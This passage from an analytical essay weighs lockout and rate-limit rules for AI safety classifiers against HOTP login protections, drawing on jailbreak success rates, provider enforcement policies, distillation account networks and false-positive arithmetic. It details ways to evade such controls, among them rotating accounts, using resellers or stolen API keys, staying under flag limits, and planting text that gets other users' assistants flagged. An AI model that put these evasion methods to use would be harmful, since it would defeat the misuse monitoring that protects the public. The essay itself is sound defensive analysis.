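| 5 hours | 600 | 300 | 2.6 days | 30 |
| 6 hours | 720 | 360 | 3.8 days | 36 |
| 7 hours | 840 | 420 | 5.1 days | 42 |

These are rough figures, and testers who used automated tools may have made many more attempts. If the figures are roughly right, either scheme would only slightly inconvenience the six-hour search. Ten accounts would each get 36 flags and spend about 55 minutes waiting, well within the six hours. The stricter lockout would use up 36 accounts, which at a dollar each would cost less than many monthly subscriptions to an AI service. With a limit of 100 flags, four accounts would be enough.

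Some attacks need even fewer attempts. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested published jailbreak techniques on six models with 100 harmful goals. They allowed between 5 and 80 attempts per goal, depending on the family of techniques, and counted a goal as achieved if any attempt worked. The table shows the best result at each attempt limit for two of the models.

| Attempts allowed per goal | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
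|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 8% |
| 15 | 16% | 44% |
| 36 | 98% | 60% |
| 80 | 87% | 17% |

The results don't rise steadily with the budget because each family of techniques had its own budget. Just repeating the harmful request achieved little. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it succeeded on 5% of the goals within 5 attempts and on 9% within 80. The choice of technique mattered much more than the number of attempts, and a limit on attempts does nothing about a technique that works almost immediately, since five attempts can't trigger a lockout that needs 10 flags.

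These numbers call for caution because the models are old and, in this part of the study, Luo and Han tested them without extra defences. The results therefore reflect only the models' own refusals, and a separate classifier would have stopped some of the successful attempts. But a limit that counts only the classifier's flags would miss attempts that the main model refuses by itself. The provider would have to count refusals as well to catch people who are probing both layers.

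The rule stops someone who needs hundreds of thousands of flagged attempts and has only a few accounts. That probably describes many people who might get hold of a search program but have no organisation supporting them. The rule doesn't stop someone with thousands of cheap accounts, or an expert who needs only a few hundred attempts.

The rule can still make a quick success less useful. As with cyberattacks, OpenAI expects serious biological harm to require repeated help from the model. Suppose a project takes 100 exchanges, and the attacker has to find a new narrow jailbreak for each one, drawing 10 flags each time. Each search is short, but together they produce 1,000 flags. That means 29 days of waiting on one account under the growing delay, or 100 accounts under the stricter lockout. An attacker with a universal jailbreak that the classifier rarely flags would avoid nearly all of the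 waiting or extra accounts.

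## Whose attempts can be counted when every user faces the same filter?

HOTP's server counts failures against the device under attack. Someone guessing Alice's codes gets no extra guesses by changing names or internet addresses, because every wrong guess is counted against Alice's device.

Alice pays for this protection, since a lockout also stops her from logging in. Everyone else can log in as usual.

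An attacker targets an AI company's filter, which all the company's customers share. Suppose the company copied HOTP's rule literally and kept one tally of flagged requests for the whole filter. If the service handled ten million requests a day and the classifier flagged one in a thousand, the tally would reach 10 in about a minute and a half, and a lockout would then shut out every customer. Anyone could also trigger that lockout deliberately by sending ten forbidden requests. Under the growing delay with T = 5, the hundredth flag would make everyone wait more than eight minutes.

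So the company has to count against the sender, who can come back under another name and find the same filter there.

Attempts from different accounts also count toward the same search, because every account faces the same classifier. If it flags a certain wording on one account, the searcher doesn't have to try that wording on another. In HOTP, by contrast, every token has its own key, so wrong guesses at Alice's code reveal nothing about Bob's.

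### What OpenAI does about repeated flags

OpenAI describes its response to repeated flags in its documentation for developers, whose software sends requests to OpenAI's models through an interface called the API. OpenAI calls each such customer an organisation. An organisation may be a single programmer or may run an app with a million users, so it isn't always clear who "the sender" is.

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for GPT-5 and later models, the mildest step is to hold back an answer during an extra check. This is much weaker than HOTP's growing delay, because the wait lasts only as long as the check, and the company describes nothing that would lengthen it with each flag. A program that sends queries day and night would therefore face roughly the same delay at each check.

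When an account makes a run of risky requests, OpenAI adds checks designed to cover both ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, so activity in one can slow down the other. This resembles HOTP's requirement to count attempts across sessions, at least for someone who keeps using the same account. A user who doesn't want to wait may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster, less capable model without these extra checks, although OpenAI's other safeguards still apply.

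When an organisation using the API repeatedly reaches a high risk threshold, OpenAI's next step is to return an error and send a warning email. HOTP's procedure also includes a notice, but it goes to the token's owner, who is probably the victim, whereas OpenAI's email goes to the organisation that sent the requests. The email can help an honest business look for the customer responsible, but it also lets an attacker know when to switch accounts.

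If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5. This corresponds to HOTP's lockout, except that the limit is a number of days, not attempts. A program sending one query per second could make 604,800 queries in seven days, or 92% of the 660,000 that AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers took. The errors OpenAI returns in the meantime could stop such a search much earlier, but OpenAI doesn't specify how many requests they affect.

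OpenAI also has separate rules for models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, it may temporarily revoke access once suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. Seven days appears to be the length of the suspension here, rather than a grace period as under the other rules, since customers who need access back "before the 7-day period ends" should contact support.

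OpenAI can also block a single end user of a customer's app, if the customer assigns its users safety identifiers. When OpenAI is highly confident that someone has violated its policies, it blocks that person's identifier from its models, and it says it currently has no way to unblock one. This is harsher than NIST's rule for login codes, under which the owner of a disabled device can register it again. But the block applies only to the identifier, so a blocked person may be able to get a new one by opening another account with the same app. OpenAI asks its customers to prevent that.

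Finally, the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. This comes closest to locking the target, because innocent users lose access too. For the cybersecurity models, OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation if it doesn't send user identifiers. If it does, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Any business with many users therefore has a good reason to send identifiers.

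### Keeping one count per user

A safety identifier is a string of characters unique to each end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making it by hashing the person's username or email address, that is, scrambling it with a one-way function. OpenAI can then see that a thousand requests came from the same person without learning who that is.

This works only if the customer sends identifiers, which OpenAI recommends but doesn't require. Identifiers also don't carry over between APIs or sessions. A customer whose app offers typed chat through one API and live voice through another has to send the same identifier with the chat requests and again for each voice session. If it leaves the identifier out for voice, OpenAI can't use it to connect flags from chat and voice.

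M'Raihi and colleagues make the operator responsible for counting attempts across sessions. OpenAI applies its limits whether or not the customer wants them, but it relies on the customer to keep each user's attempts under a single count.

For apps that let people try a product without logging in, OpenAI suggests sending a session ID as the identifier, so every new session starts with a clean record. Microsoft's login system had the same weakness when Oasis Security tested it. A business that offers such a trial could add its own limit, for instance on the total number of flags from all logged-out visitors. Enforcing that limit would amount to locking the target, but it would shut off only the free trial.

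Even a stable identifier normally works only within one business, because two apps will usually label the same person differently unless both hash the same email address in the same way. A dishonest business could also invent a new label for every request, but that wouldn't reduce OpenAI's count for the whole organisation.

Anthropic similarly lets customers choose whether to pass on hashed user IDs, which help it pinpoint violations, according to its *API Safeguards Tools*. It also suggests that customers require people to sign up, and warn, throttle or suspend repeat violators. A customer that throttles or suspends them is itself applying something like HOTP's rule. It may be able to act sooner than Anthropic because it knows its own users, but it sees only the part of a search that passes through its own app.

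### Warnings, bans and appeals at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts violate its usage policy. For API customers, the warnings depend on whether violations across the whole account reach a threshold, so a customer shouldn't be able to avoid them by splitting requests between programs on the same account. Repeated violations, breaking the terms of service, or opening an account from an unsupported location can lead to a ban. Anthropic also puts organisations on hold for unusual activity, which can affect members whose own accounts are in good standing. Banned users can appeal, and members of an organisation on hold can request a review.

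Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to the July edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The January edition gave 1.45 million for the previous half-year. Between January and June, the company received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equivalent to about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans.

These totals show that Anthropic can close accounts on a very large scale, but we can't work out from them how many people it stopped. Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason, and one person who loses a thousand accounts adds a thousand to the total. The low number of appeals is also hard to interpret, because someone with many disposable accounts has little reason to appeal.

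Google counts attempts by project, the unit in which customers organise their use of its Gemini models. Under its *Additional usage policies*, staff may manually review a project that consistently shows suspicious activity. The company may then email the customer, limit or suspend access, or, as a last resort, close it permanently. It keeps prompts and answers for 55 days to help with this monitoring. A permanent closure can extend to other Google services, which would be a serious loss for someone who also uses the account for email and documents, but would matter much less to someone who opened it only to search for inputs that pass the filter.

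Neither company publishes the number of flags that triggers each step. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the risk as they could for a HOTP server with known settings, because the limit might be 10 flags or 1,000. The secrecy makes sense, because a searcher who knew the limit could stop using each account just before reaching it and keep a supply of accounts that look legitimate.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post mainly about violence, explains that trained staff review flagged accounts and conversations in context. If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI may ban the user's other accounts as well and try to stop the user from opening new ones. This is closer to counting attempts by person than by account, but OpenAI first has to work out which accounts belong to the same person.

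### How many accounts one group can get

The best public evidence comes from distillation, training an AI model on a stronger model's answers. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude. Unauthorised distillers mainly want to collect answers, not find a jailbreak, but like people searching for one, they need a very large number of queries and have to keep going when the provider bans their accounts.

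Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese AI companies made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000.

That is about seven times the 3,300 accounts that the search against Anthropic's classifiers would use up if each account were locked after 100 flags, but fewer than the 33,000 it would need if each were locked after 10. So a strict lockout could still strain a group with thousands of accounts, as long as it took effect immediately and the group couldn't easily replace the locked accounts.

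Unfortunately, replacement accounts seem easy to get. Anthropic found that the companies bought access from commercial proxy services that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Accounts used for a jailbreak search would probably not last as long as accounts used for distillation. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, and Moonshot's must have averaged thousands, since it used only hundreds of accounts. They could last because a typical distillation request looks harmless on its own. An account used for a search might get its first flag within seconds. So the 24,000 figure is better evidence of how many accounts a well-funded group can open than of how many queries a searcher could send from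 them.

The US government has described account networks on a similar scale. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI* quotes a White House memo of April 2026 that refers to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that in September, three US security agencies described systems that route millions of requests across different accounts and platforms. The government may have relied partly on the AI companies' own reports, so this isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

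Attempts are also harder to count because customers can reach Claude through Anthropic or several cloud companies. Flags on one platform don't count towards a limit on another unless the companies combine their records. Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators of distillation with cloud providers and other AI companies.

Large networks do leave traces that link their accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic used IP addresses and data attached to the requests to work out who was behind the campaigns. A provider can use such links to combine the flags from many accounts, for example by keeping one count per payment card. It can also compare the requests themselves. But Moonshot used several types of account, which made its activity harder to recognise as a single campaign.

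### When the account holder isn't the sender

A searcher may not need to open any accounts. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman (2026) describes resellers in Beijing who sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. They advertise openly, take payment through ordinary Chinese payment apps, and forward each customer's requests through accounts registered abroad. The AI company sees only the reseller's account, so any flags go on that account's record. If the company bans the account, the reseller can move the customer to another.

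Some resellers use other people's accounts. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) summarises a report by Google's threat intelligence team on the theft of API keys, the passwords that software uses to call an AI model. Thieves ran up more than $100,000 in charges on some victims' accounts in a single day. At the prices AISI paid, that would cover about 300 searches like the one against Anthropic's classifiers. One service, Jet Night, sells unlimited access for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys.

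When a key is stolen, HOTP's notice to the user becomes useful again. The account holder is a victim, as Alice was, and a warning email gives them a reason to check the account and cancel the key. A lockout would interrupt their work, but it would also stop the charges. A provider that sees a sudden run of flags on an old account with a good record should consider theft before permanently banning the customer.

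In other cases, the sender may not know which company is counting their attempts. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese AI companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts to pass their own customers' prompts to Claude and presented the answers as their own. Under this arrangement, a warning from Anthropic would not reach the customer who wrote the prompt.

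Still, resellers may not be a reliable way to run a search. A reseller needs working accounts to serve its other customers, so a customer who gets thousands of them banned hurts its business. If the provider locked accounts after 10 flags, a full search would use up more accounts than the largest network Anthropic described was running at one time. The reseller would then have a reason to charge much more than $60 or to limit how much each customer can send. A lenient or slow lockout wouldn't give it that reason.

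### Identity checks

Identity checks make it harder for a blocked user to return under another name. OpenAI advises businesses that build on its models to have users register and log in, perhaps through an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook account. It says that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. The table shows what a blocked searcher would need in order to start again, depending on where the provider keeps the count.

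| Count attached to | What the searcher needs for a clean record |
|---|---|
| A session | A new session |
| A safety identifier | A new account with the same app, or a different app |
| An account with the AI company | Another account |
| A payment card | Another card |
| A verified person | Another person's identity document and face |

Anthropic has begun to use the strictest of these in some cases. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask for verification when someone wants to use certain capabilities, or as part of its integrity and safety checks. The person needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also has to give its legal name, address and registration number.

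A check like this could work well with a count of flags. Suppose a provider asked for identification after the fifth flag on an account. An honest user could show a passport and carry on. A searcher who refused would in effect be permanently locked out after five flags, and the search against Anthropic's classifiers would use up 66,000 unverified accounts. A searcher who agreed would get some more attempts, but the provider could attach all further flags to one person and then lock that person out of every account they own.

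The provider would have to remember whom it had banned, or the same passport could open a second account. Even then, a searcher could steal accounts that had already passed the check or pay other people to verify new ones. A verified reseller would still send requests from many unknown customers. But all of these take more money or effort than an ordinary sign-up.

One drawback for users is a loss of privacy. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can look at them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't use the data to train its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the policy in force since 8 July 2026 also covers templates of facial geometry, which may count as biometric data under US state laws. If those templates leaked,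 users couldn't replace their faces the way they could replace a password.

An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the requirement applies to a "small subset of users" with flagged accounts. This spares most people, but anyone the classifier flagged by mistake still faces the check. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital identity documents or temporary paper ones, so a person without a current physical document has no obvious way to verify. Others may have good reasons not to link their names to their questions, even harmless ones.

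### Trusted access

AI companies also use identity checks to give some customers more freedom. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers security professionals models with classifiers that block less. It has three tiers (Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access), and the requirements rise with the level of access. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

These programmes can make a limit on flags more practical. Someone who analyses malware for a living may trigger a cybersecurity classifier many times a day, so a low limit would soon lock them out. If the provider moves such people to a separate tier, it can set a lower limit for ordinary users, because fewer honest professionals remain among them. Approved users also have more to lose, since Anthropic can withdraw their access and aims to reply to an application within seven business days, whereas a new ordinary account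 may take minutes to open.

The companies also try to ensure that only the approved customer sends requests. OpenAI ties approval to a particular person or service, project, model and product, and doesn't let customers in managed workspaces extend it to third parties. Customers using its GPT-6 Cyber model must register the IP addresses they will use. Anthropic requires separate approval for security services that its customers sell to others. Clients of those services may receive finished work, such as a report, but can't send prompts to the model.

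Stolen access is an even bigger concern here because it comes with a weaker filter. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require Defense-tier customers to replace API keys with a phishing-resistant login. A six-digit HOTP code wouldn't qualify, since an attacker can trick the user into typing it into a fake website. Until the December deadline, these customers' API keys expire every seven days, which limits how long a thief can use one.

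To monitor approved users for misuse, Anthropic also requires data retention by default, though some organisations are exempt. An approved customer therefore usually gives up some confidentiality in exchange for fewer blocks. On Amazon's Bedrock cloud platform, which doesn't yet support human review of flags, the programme is open only to organisations already exempt from data retention.

Trusted access doesn't protect the public filter, which a searcher can still probe from ordinary accounts. The company could prevent this by removing the most dangerous capabilities from its public models and offering them only to approved customers. The possible senders would then be far fewer and all known to the company, so counting attempts against each sender would work almost as well as HOTP's count against the device.

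But who gets approved matters more as fewer capabilities remain public. Anthropic may turn down organisations whose identity it can't confirm, or that could be legally forced to hand over access. It is also more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. For the highest tier, it reviews each organisation together with the US government, so access for defenders in other countries depends partly on that government's view of them. Independent researchers can apply only for the Defense tier, and need a paid plan. A researcher who has shown a passport may still be blocked when a company employee doing the same work is not.

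## How many honest users would a lockout catch?

A HOTP server always determines correctly whether an attempt failed, but a failed attempt may still come from an honest user who misread the display or whose token is out of sync with the server.

The classifier sometimes flags harmless inputs, so a provider that locks accounts after a set number of flags will lock out some people who did nothing wrong. How many are locked out depends mainly on how often the classifier flags honest users and how low the provider sets the limit.

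### How often the filters flag people

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Some of those flags were correct, so the average false-positive rate must have been lower than 5%.

The rate was high because Anthropic deliberately widened the safety margin so that it could release the model sooner. It initially blocked almost everything in biology, and it says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The high rate seemed acceptable because a flagged user normally still got an answer from a weaker model.

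That reasoning fails if flags also count towards a lockout. Many users will put up with a slightly worse answer now and then, but few would accept losing their account after the third such answer. A provider that wants to count flags could use two thresholds, a low one for blocking a request and a higher one for counting it against the user.

The rate also changes whenever the company retrains a classifier. At the end of June, Anthropic introduced one that stopped a newly reported way around the filter in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. A programmer could have been flagged more often in July than in early June without doing anything differently.

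Since then the rates have mostly come down. In Anthropic's tests, an August update cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, cut cybersecurity interventions per session by roughly 60% for some users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model confirms that it produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.2, the November version, also has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

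Cunningham and colleagues ran the classifier system they built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background on a month of real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. This rate is per query, whereas the 5% is per session. If a session has 20 queries, 0.05% per query means a flag in about 1% of sessions. The system also covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's safeguards cover cybersecurity and distillation as well.

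The same caution applies to the improvement Cunningham and colleagues report, from 0.38% for the first version of the method to 0.05% for theirs. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured the 0.38% on 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic in their test, so most of the drop seems to have come before the new design.

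The number of honest users locked out also depends on which flags the provider counts. In the newer system, the first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second for a closer check, over a hundred times the share that the system finally flagged. Counting first-stage flags would lock out a large share of ordinary users within days.

Even a classifier that made no mistakes would flag honest people. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, where a company hires someone to break into its own systems. Fable 5 is meant to block such requests because the classifier can't determine whether the user has permission. The classifier is therefore following the policy when it flags a penetration tester, but it would be wrong to treat that person as an attacker.

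### From flags to lockouts

Suppose an honest user has 100 sessions, each with the same chance *p* of a false flag, and the provider locks the account at the third flag. The chance of getting exactly *k* flags is

C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* sessions out of 100. The user keeps the account with zero, one or two flags.

If *p* is 1%, the chances of zero, one and two flags are 36.6%, 37.0% and 18.5%, so about 8% of honest users lose their accounts. If *p* is 5%, 88% lose their accounts. Someone who uses the model once a day reaches 100 sessions in a little over three months.

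False-positive rates of 1% and 5% are a reasonable range to try, though neither was measured on a current model. Within that range, modest improvements in the classifier greatly reduce the share of honest users locked out. Reducing a 5% rate by 60%, to 2%, lowers that share from 88% to 32%. Reducing the rate by 85%, to 0.75%, lowers the share to 4%.

Suppose the service has a million users, of whom 100 are attackers, and the false-flag rate is 1%. The rule locks out all 100 attackers but also about 79,400 honest users, so about one locked account in 800 belongs to an attacker. At a false-flag rate of 5%, the share falls to about one in 8,800.

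The number of attackers is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If there were 10,000 attackers, or 100 with 100 accounts each, about one locked account in nine would be an attacker's. In either case, about 79,000 honest users would also be locked out.

### When the same people get most of the flags

The calculation assumes that everyone has the same chance of a false flag, but the chance depends on what people ask about. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that, in June, even the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 switch to a weaker model. A biology student would have run into this far more often than a novelist.

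Fable 5's safeguards flagged under 5% of sessions on average, but independent tests suggest that they flagged some kinds of work far more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 56% when refusals counted as wrong answers, which implies that the filters blocked close to 40% of the questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those the safeguards diverted to it. The combined score was 22.0%, so the safeguards must have diverted about 15% of the tasks.

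Anthropic expected the effects of one safeguard, aimed at people developing advanced AI models, to be even more concentrated. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, it estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their traffic. Anthropic later changed the safeguard after criticism.

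Developers sometimes test their classifiers on the kind of harmless work most likely to be flagged. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set theirs to flag at most 5% of a collection of harmless but difficult cybersecurity sessions. At that setting it caught 93% of the harmful passages in a separate test. The 5% rate may be about right for a security engineer whose normal work resembles those sessions, though it doesn't apply to ordinary users. At that rate, the engineer would have an 88% chance of losing the account within 100 sessions under a three-flag limit.

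Suppose false flags are so uneven that nine users in ten never get one, while the remaining tenth get one in 10% of their sessions. The average is still 1%. With a limit of three flags, nearly everyone in that tenth loses their account within 100 sessions. The lockout then catches about 10% of all honest users, slightly more than the 8% calculated above, but now nearly all of them are from the same few professions.

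### Raising the limit

The provider could lock out fewer honest users by setting a higher limit. A search like AISI's would trigger an estimated 330,000 flags, so the provider doesn't need to lock an account at the third flag. The table shows the share of honest users who would lose their accounts within 100 sessions and the number of accounts the search would use up.

| Limit | Everyone flagged in 1% of sessions | Everyone flagged in 5% of sessions | One user in ten flagged in 10% of sessions, the rest never | Accounts used up by the search |
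|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 flags | 8% | 88% | 10% | 110,000 |
| 10 flags | 1 in 13 million | 2.8% | 5.5% | 33,000 |
| 20 flags | practically none | 1 in 10 million | 0.02% | 16,500 |
| 100 flags | practically none | practically none | practically none | 3,300 |

If flags were spread evenly across honest users at a rate of 1%, a limit of 10 would lock out almost none of them. If the average were still 1% but some users were flagged more often than others, the same limit would lock out 5.5% of honest users. A provider that looked only at its average rate would therefore badly underestimate the harm.

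A limit of 20 works much better. In the uneven case, it locks out about 200 honest users in a million, so if there are 100 attackers, they hold a third of the locked accounts. The search still uses up 16,500 accounts.

With a limit of 100 flags, someone who has one session a day and gets a flag in 10% of them takes nearly three years to reach the limit. A program that sends one query per second and gets a flag on half of them takes about three and a half minutes. So a high limit can be safe for honest users and still stop a long search on any one account. But it also makes it cheaper to spread the search over many accounts, and it does little against an expert who needs only a few hundred flags.

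### When to clear the record

People who mistype codes rarely get locked out, mainly because NIST's rule is to clear the count after a successful login. If someone mistypes one code in 20, the chance of ten mistakes in a row is about one in ten trillion.

Copying this reset in a filter would lock out far fewer honest users, but it would also let an attacker clear the record at will, because a harmless request, unlike a correct code, is no evidence of who sent it. If every session without a flag cleared the record, a user with a 5% chance of a flag per session would have only a 1.2% chance of reaching three flags in a row within 100 sessions, compared with an 88% chance of reaching three in total without the reset.

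Never clearing the record doesn't work either, because honest users keep collecting flags for as long as they use the service. If each session had a 1% chance of being flagged, a three-flag limit would lock out 8% of honest users within 100 sessions and 99.7% within 1,000.

The better solution is to let flags expire. Suppose the count resets to zero at the start of each month. With one session a day, a 1% false-flag rate and a limit of three flags, about 4% of honest users would lose their accounts within a year. Without expiry, 70% would.

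Expiry also helps a patient searcher, but not much. With a limit of 20 flags a month, an account can collect 19 each month and never reach the limit. A searcher with 1,000 accounts would then need about 17 months to collect 330,000 flags. By then the provider would probably have retrained the classifier.

There is also a practical reason to choose about a month. Anthropic keeps traffic on its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days to detect attacks and find false positives, then deletes it in almost all cases. After that, usually nobody can check the original conversation to see whether a flag was fair, so the flag shouldn't keep counting against the user.

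Providers should remove some flags sooner. When Anthropic narrowed its biology rules in August, it in effect admitted that many earlier flags had been unnecessary. A provider that counts flags could run the new classifier on the stored conversations and remove any flags it doesn't raise. Otherwise, mistakes that the company had already fixed would still count against users.

A provider could also limit the share of requests flagged instead of the number. This is fairer to heavy users, who collect more false flags because they send more requests. A searcher could lower the share by adding harmless requests, but bringing 330,000 flags down to 1% of traffic would take 33 million queries instead of 660,000. At the price AISI paid per query, the bill would rise from $330 to $16,500.

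### Counting serious flags and checking them by hand

A lockout could also protect honest users by giving more weight to serious flags, starting from Anthropic's four categories. A request to write ransomware could count fully toward the lockout, while a flagged request for ordinary debugging, which Anthropic considers benign, could count for nothing. The filter could still block both requests.

Suppose honest users get a false flag in 1% of sessions, but only one in ten of those flags is for prohibited use. If the provider counts only the prohibited-use flags, the rate falls to 0.1% per session, and a three-flag limit locks out about 150 honest users in a million. If the same million included 100 attackers, 40% of the locked accounts would belong to attackers, compared with about 0.1% if the provider counted every flag equally.

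This works only if the classifier judges severity well, and it assumes that an attacker's requests mostly look serious. Severity can be difficult to judge. Anthropic treats reverse-engineering malware as benign but debugging it as prohibited, and someone defending a company's network might do things that look like both. High-risk dual use is the hardest category to weigh, because the same request can come from a penetration tester or a criminal. For these requests, it makes sense to ask for proof of identity before locking the account, or to direct the person to a trusted access programme.

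A human reviewer can consider things the classifier missed, such as a university course or a contract for a security test. But there may be far too many cases to review. If each review takes ten minutes, finding the 100 attackers among the 79,500 accounts locked in the earlier example would take over 13,000 hours, or a week's work for about 330 people.

Anthropic now uses Claude to help sort cases for review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the conversation after each of its answers. Claude notes whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether it refused, and gives a priority score for human review with a one-sentence explanation. On Fable 5, this method caught 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier had identified, with a false-positive rate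 of 1%.

Even so, most of the flagged conversations could be false alarms. If 100 conversations in a million were high-priority, the method would find 94 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. The priority score is therefore important, because it lets reviewers start with the most worrying cases. Using the same flags to lock accounts without a review would be a mistake.

Because review takes time, a provider can combine a high automatic limit with a lower one for review. For example, it could have a person review an account after 20 flags in a month and pause the account automatically at 100. The automatic limit would stop the fast program within minutes, while a biologist with 20 flags could keep working until someone had read the conversations.

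### Locking someone else out on purpose

Attackers can also use lockouts to shut out honest users. If a HOTP server locks an account after ten failures, anyone who can reach the code prompt can lock out the owner by entering ten wrong codes. Ten million wrong codes would lock a million accounts. Asking for the password first prevents most of this, because a stranger can't reach the code prompt without it. A site that uses codes in place of passwords doesn't have that protection.

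The growing delay harms the owner less than a lockout does. With T = 5, ten wrong codes leave the owner waiting at most 50 seconds, and the attacker has to continue entering wrong codes to keep the owner out. Under a lockout, the attacker needs to act only once, and the owner may have to register the device again. That is a good reason to use the delay in a login system, although lockout is the stronger rule against a search for jailbreaks.

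An AI provider that counts flags against the sender avoids the simplest version of this attack, since a stranger can't send requests from someone else's account without stealing access to it. But the filter also checks files and web pages that the model reads, so someone could put alarming text on a page, hoping that other people's AI assistants will read it and be flagged. The provider could give less weight to flags caused by material the user didn't write, but an attacker could then try to hide requests in files.

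Businesses with many users are much more exposed to a lockout, because one customer can get the whole organisation locked out. An app with 10,000 users a day who each send ten requests would get about 50 flags a day from ordinary use, at Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 0.05% per query. A limit of 100 flags for the whole organisation would shut the app down in two days, even if nobody attacked it.

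A limit on the share of flagged requests would avoid that, but a single malicious user could still trigger it. A program that sends one request per second and has half of them flagged would add 43,200 flags in a day, raising the flagged share of the app's requests from 0.05% to 23%. The user might be searching for a jailbreak, or be a competitor who wants the app to lose its access.

Safety identifiers would let the provider block only that user. If the app itself cut off each user after ten flags, the attacker could add only ten flags to the day's usual 50 before needing a new account.

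## What does a refused attempt teach the searcher?

A limit of 20 or 100 flags stops a search only if the searcher can't learn much from 20 or 100 verdicts. This is always true of a six-digit code, because a wrong guess rules out only the code guessed. A classifier's verdicts can be far more informative.

### Guessing and learning

Information theory measures in bits how much someone learns from an answer. An answer with probability *p* provides log2(1/*p*) bits, so less likely answers provide more information. If both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely, the answer provides one bit.

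A first guess at a six-digit code fails with probability 999,999 in 1,000,000, so a failure gives the attacker only log2(1,000,000/999,999), or about 1.4 millionths of a bit, of the roughly 20 bits needed to identify the code. Even 330,000 different wrong guesses give only 0.58 bits in total, since 670,000 codes remain possible. A single classifier verdict gives 1 bit if passing and refusal were equally likely beforehand.

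The information in a verdict depends on how often the classifier flags the searcher's queries. If it flags half of them, each verdict provides one bit on average. If it flags one in ten, the average falls to 0.47 bits, and at one in a hundred it is 0.08. If it flags everything, the searcher learns nothing, and the filter is about as uninformative as a HOTP server. These figures are upper limits on the useful information, because some of what a searcher learns about the classifier may not help anyone get past it.

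If an HOTP server rejected a wrong code and also told the attacker whether the correct code was higher or lower, each guess could eliminate half of the remaining codes instead of only one.

| Guesses | Chance of success if the server only rejects | Chance if it also answers "higher" or "lower" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0005% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.0015% | 3.3% |
| 19 | 0.0019% | 52% |
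| 20 | 0.002% | 100% |

In the middle column, the chance grows in proportion to the number of guesses, so M'Raihi and colleagues could give a simple formula for it. In the right-hand column, it roughly doubles with every guess, so a lockout after 10 failures would still give reasonable protection, but NIST's maximum of 100 would give none.

A search against a safety filter falls somewhere between the two columns, and nobody knows exactly where. Verdicts that don't flag anything also help the searcher, but a limit on flags doesn't count them.

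### What the theory of evasion proves

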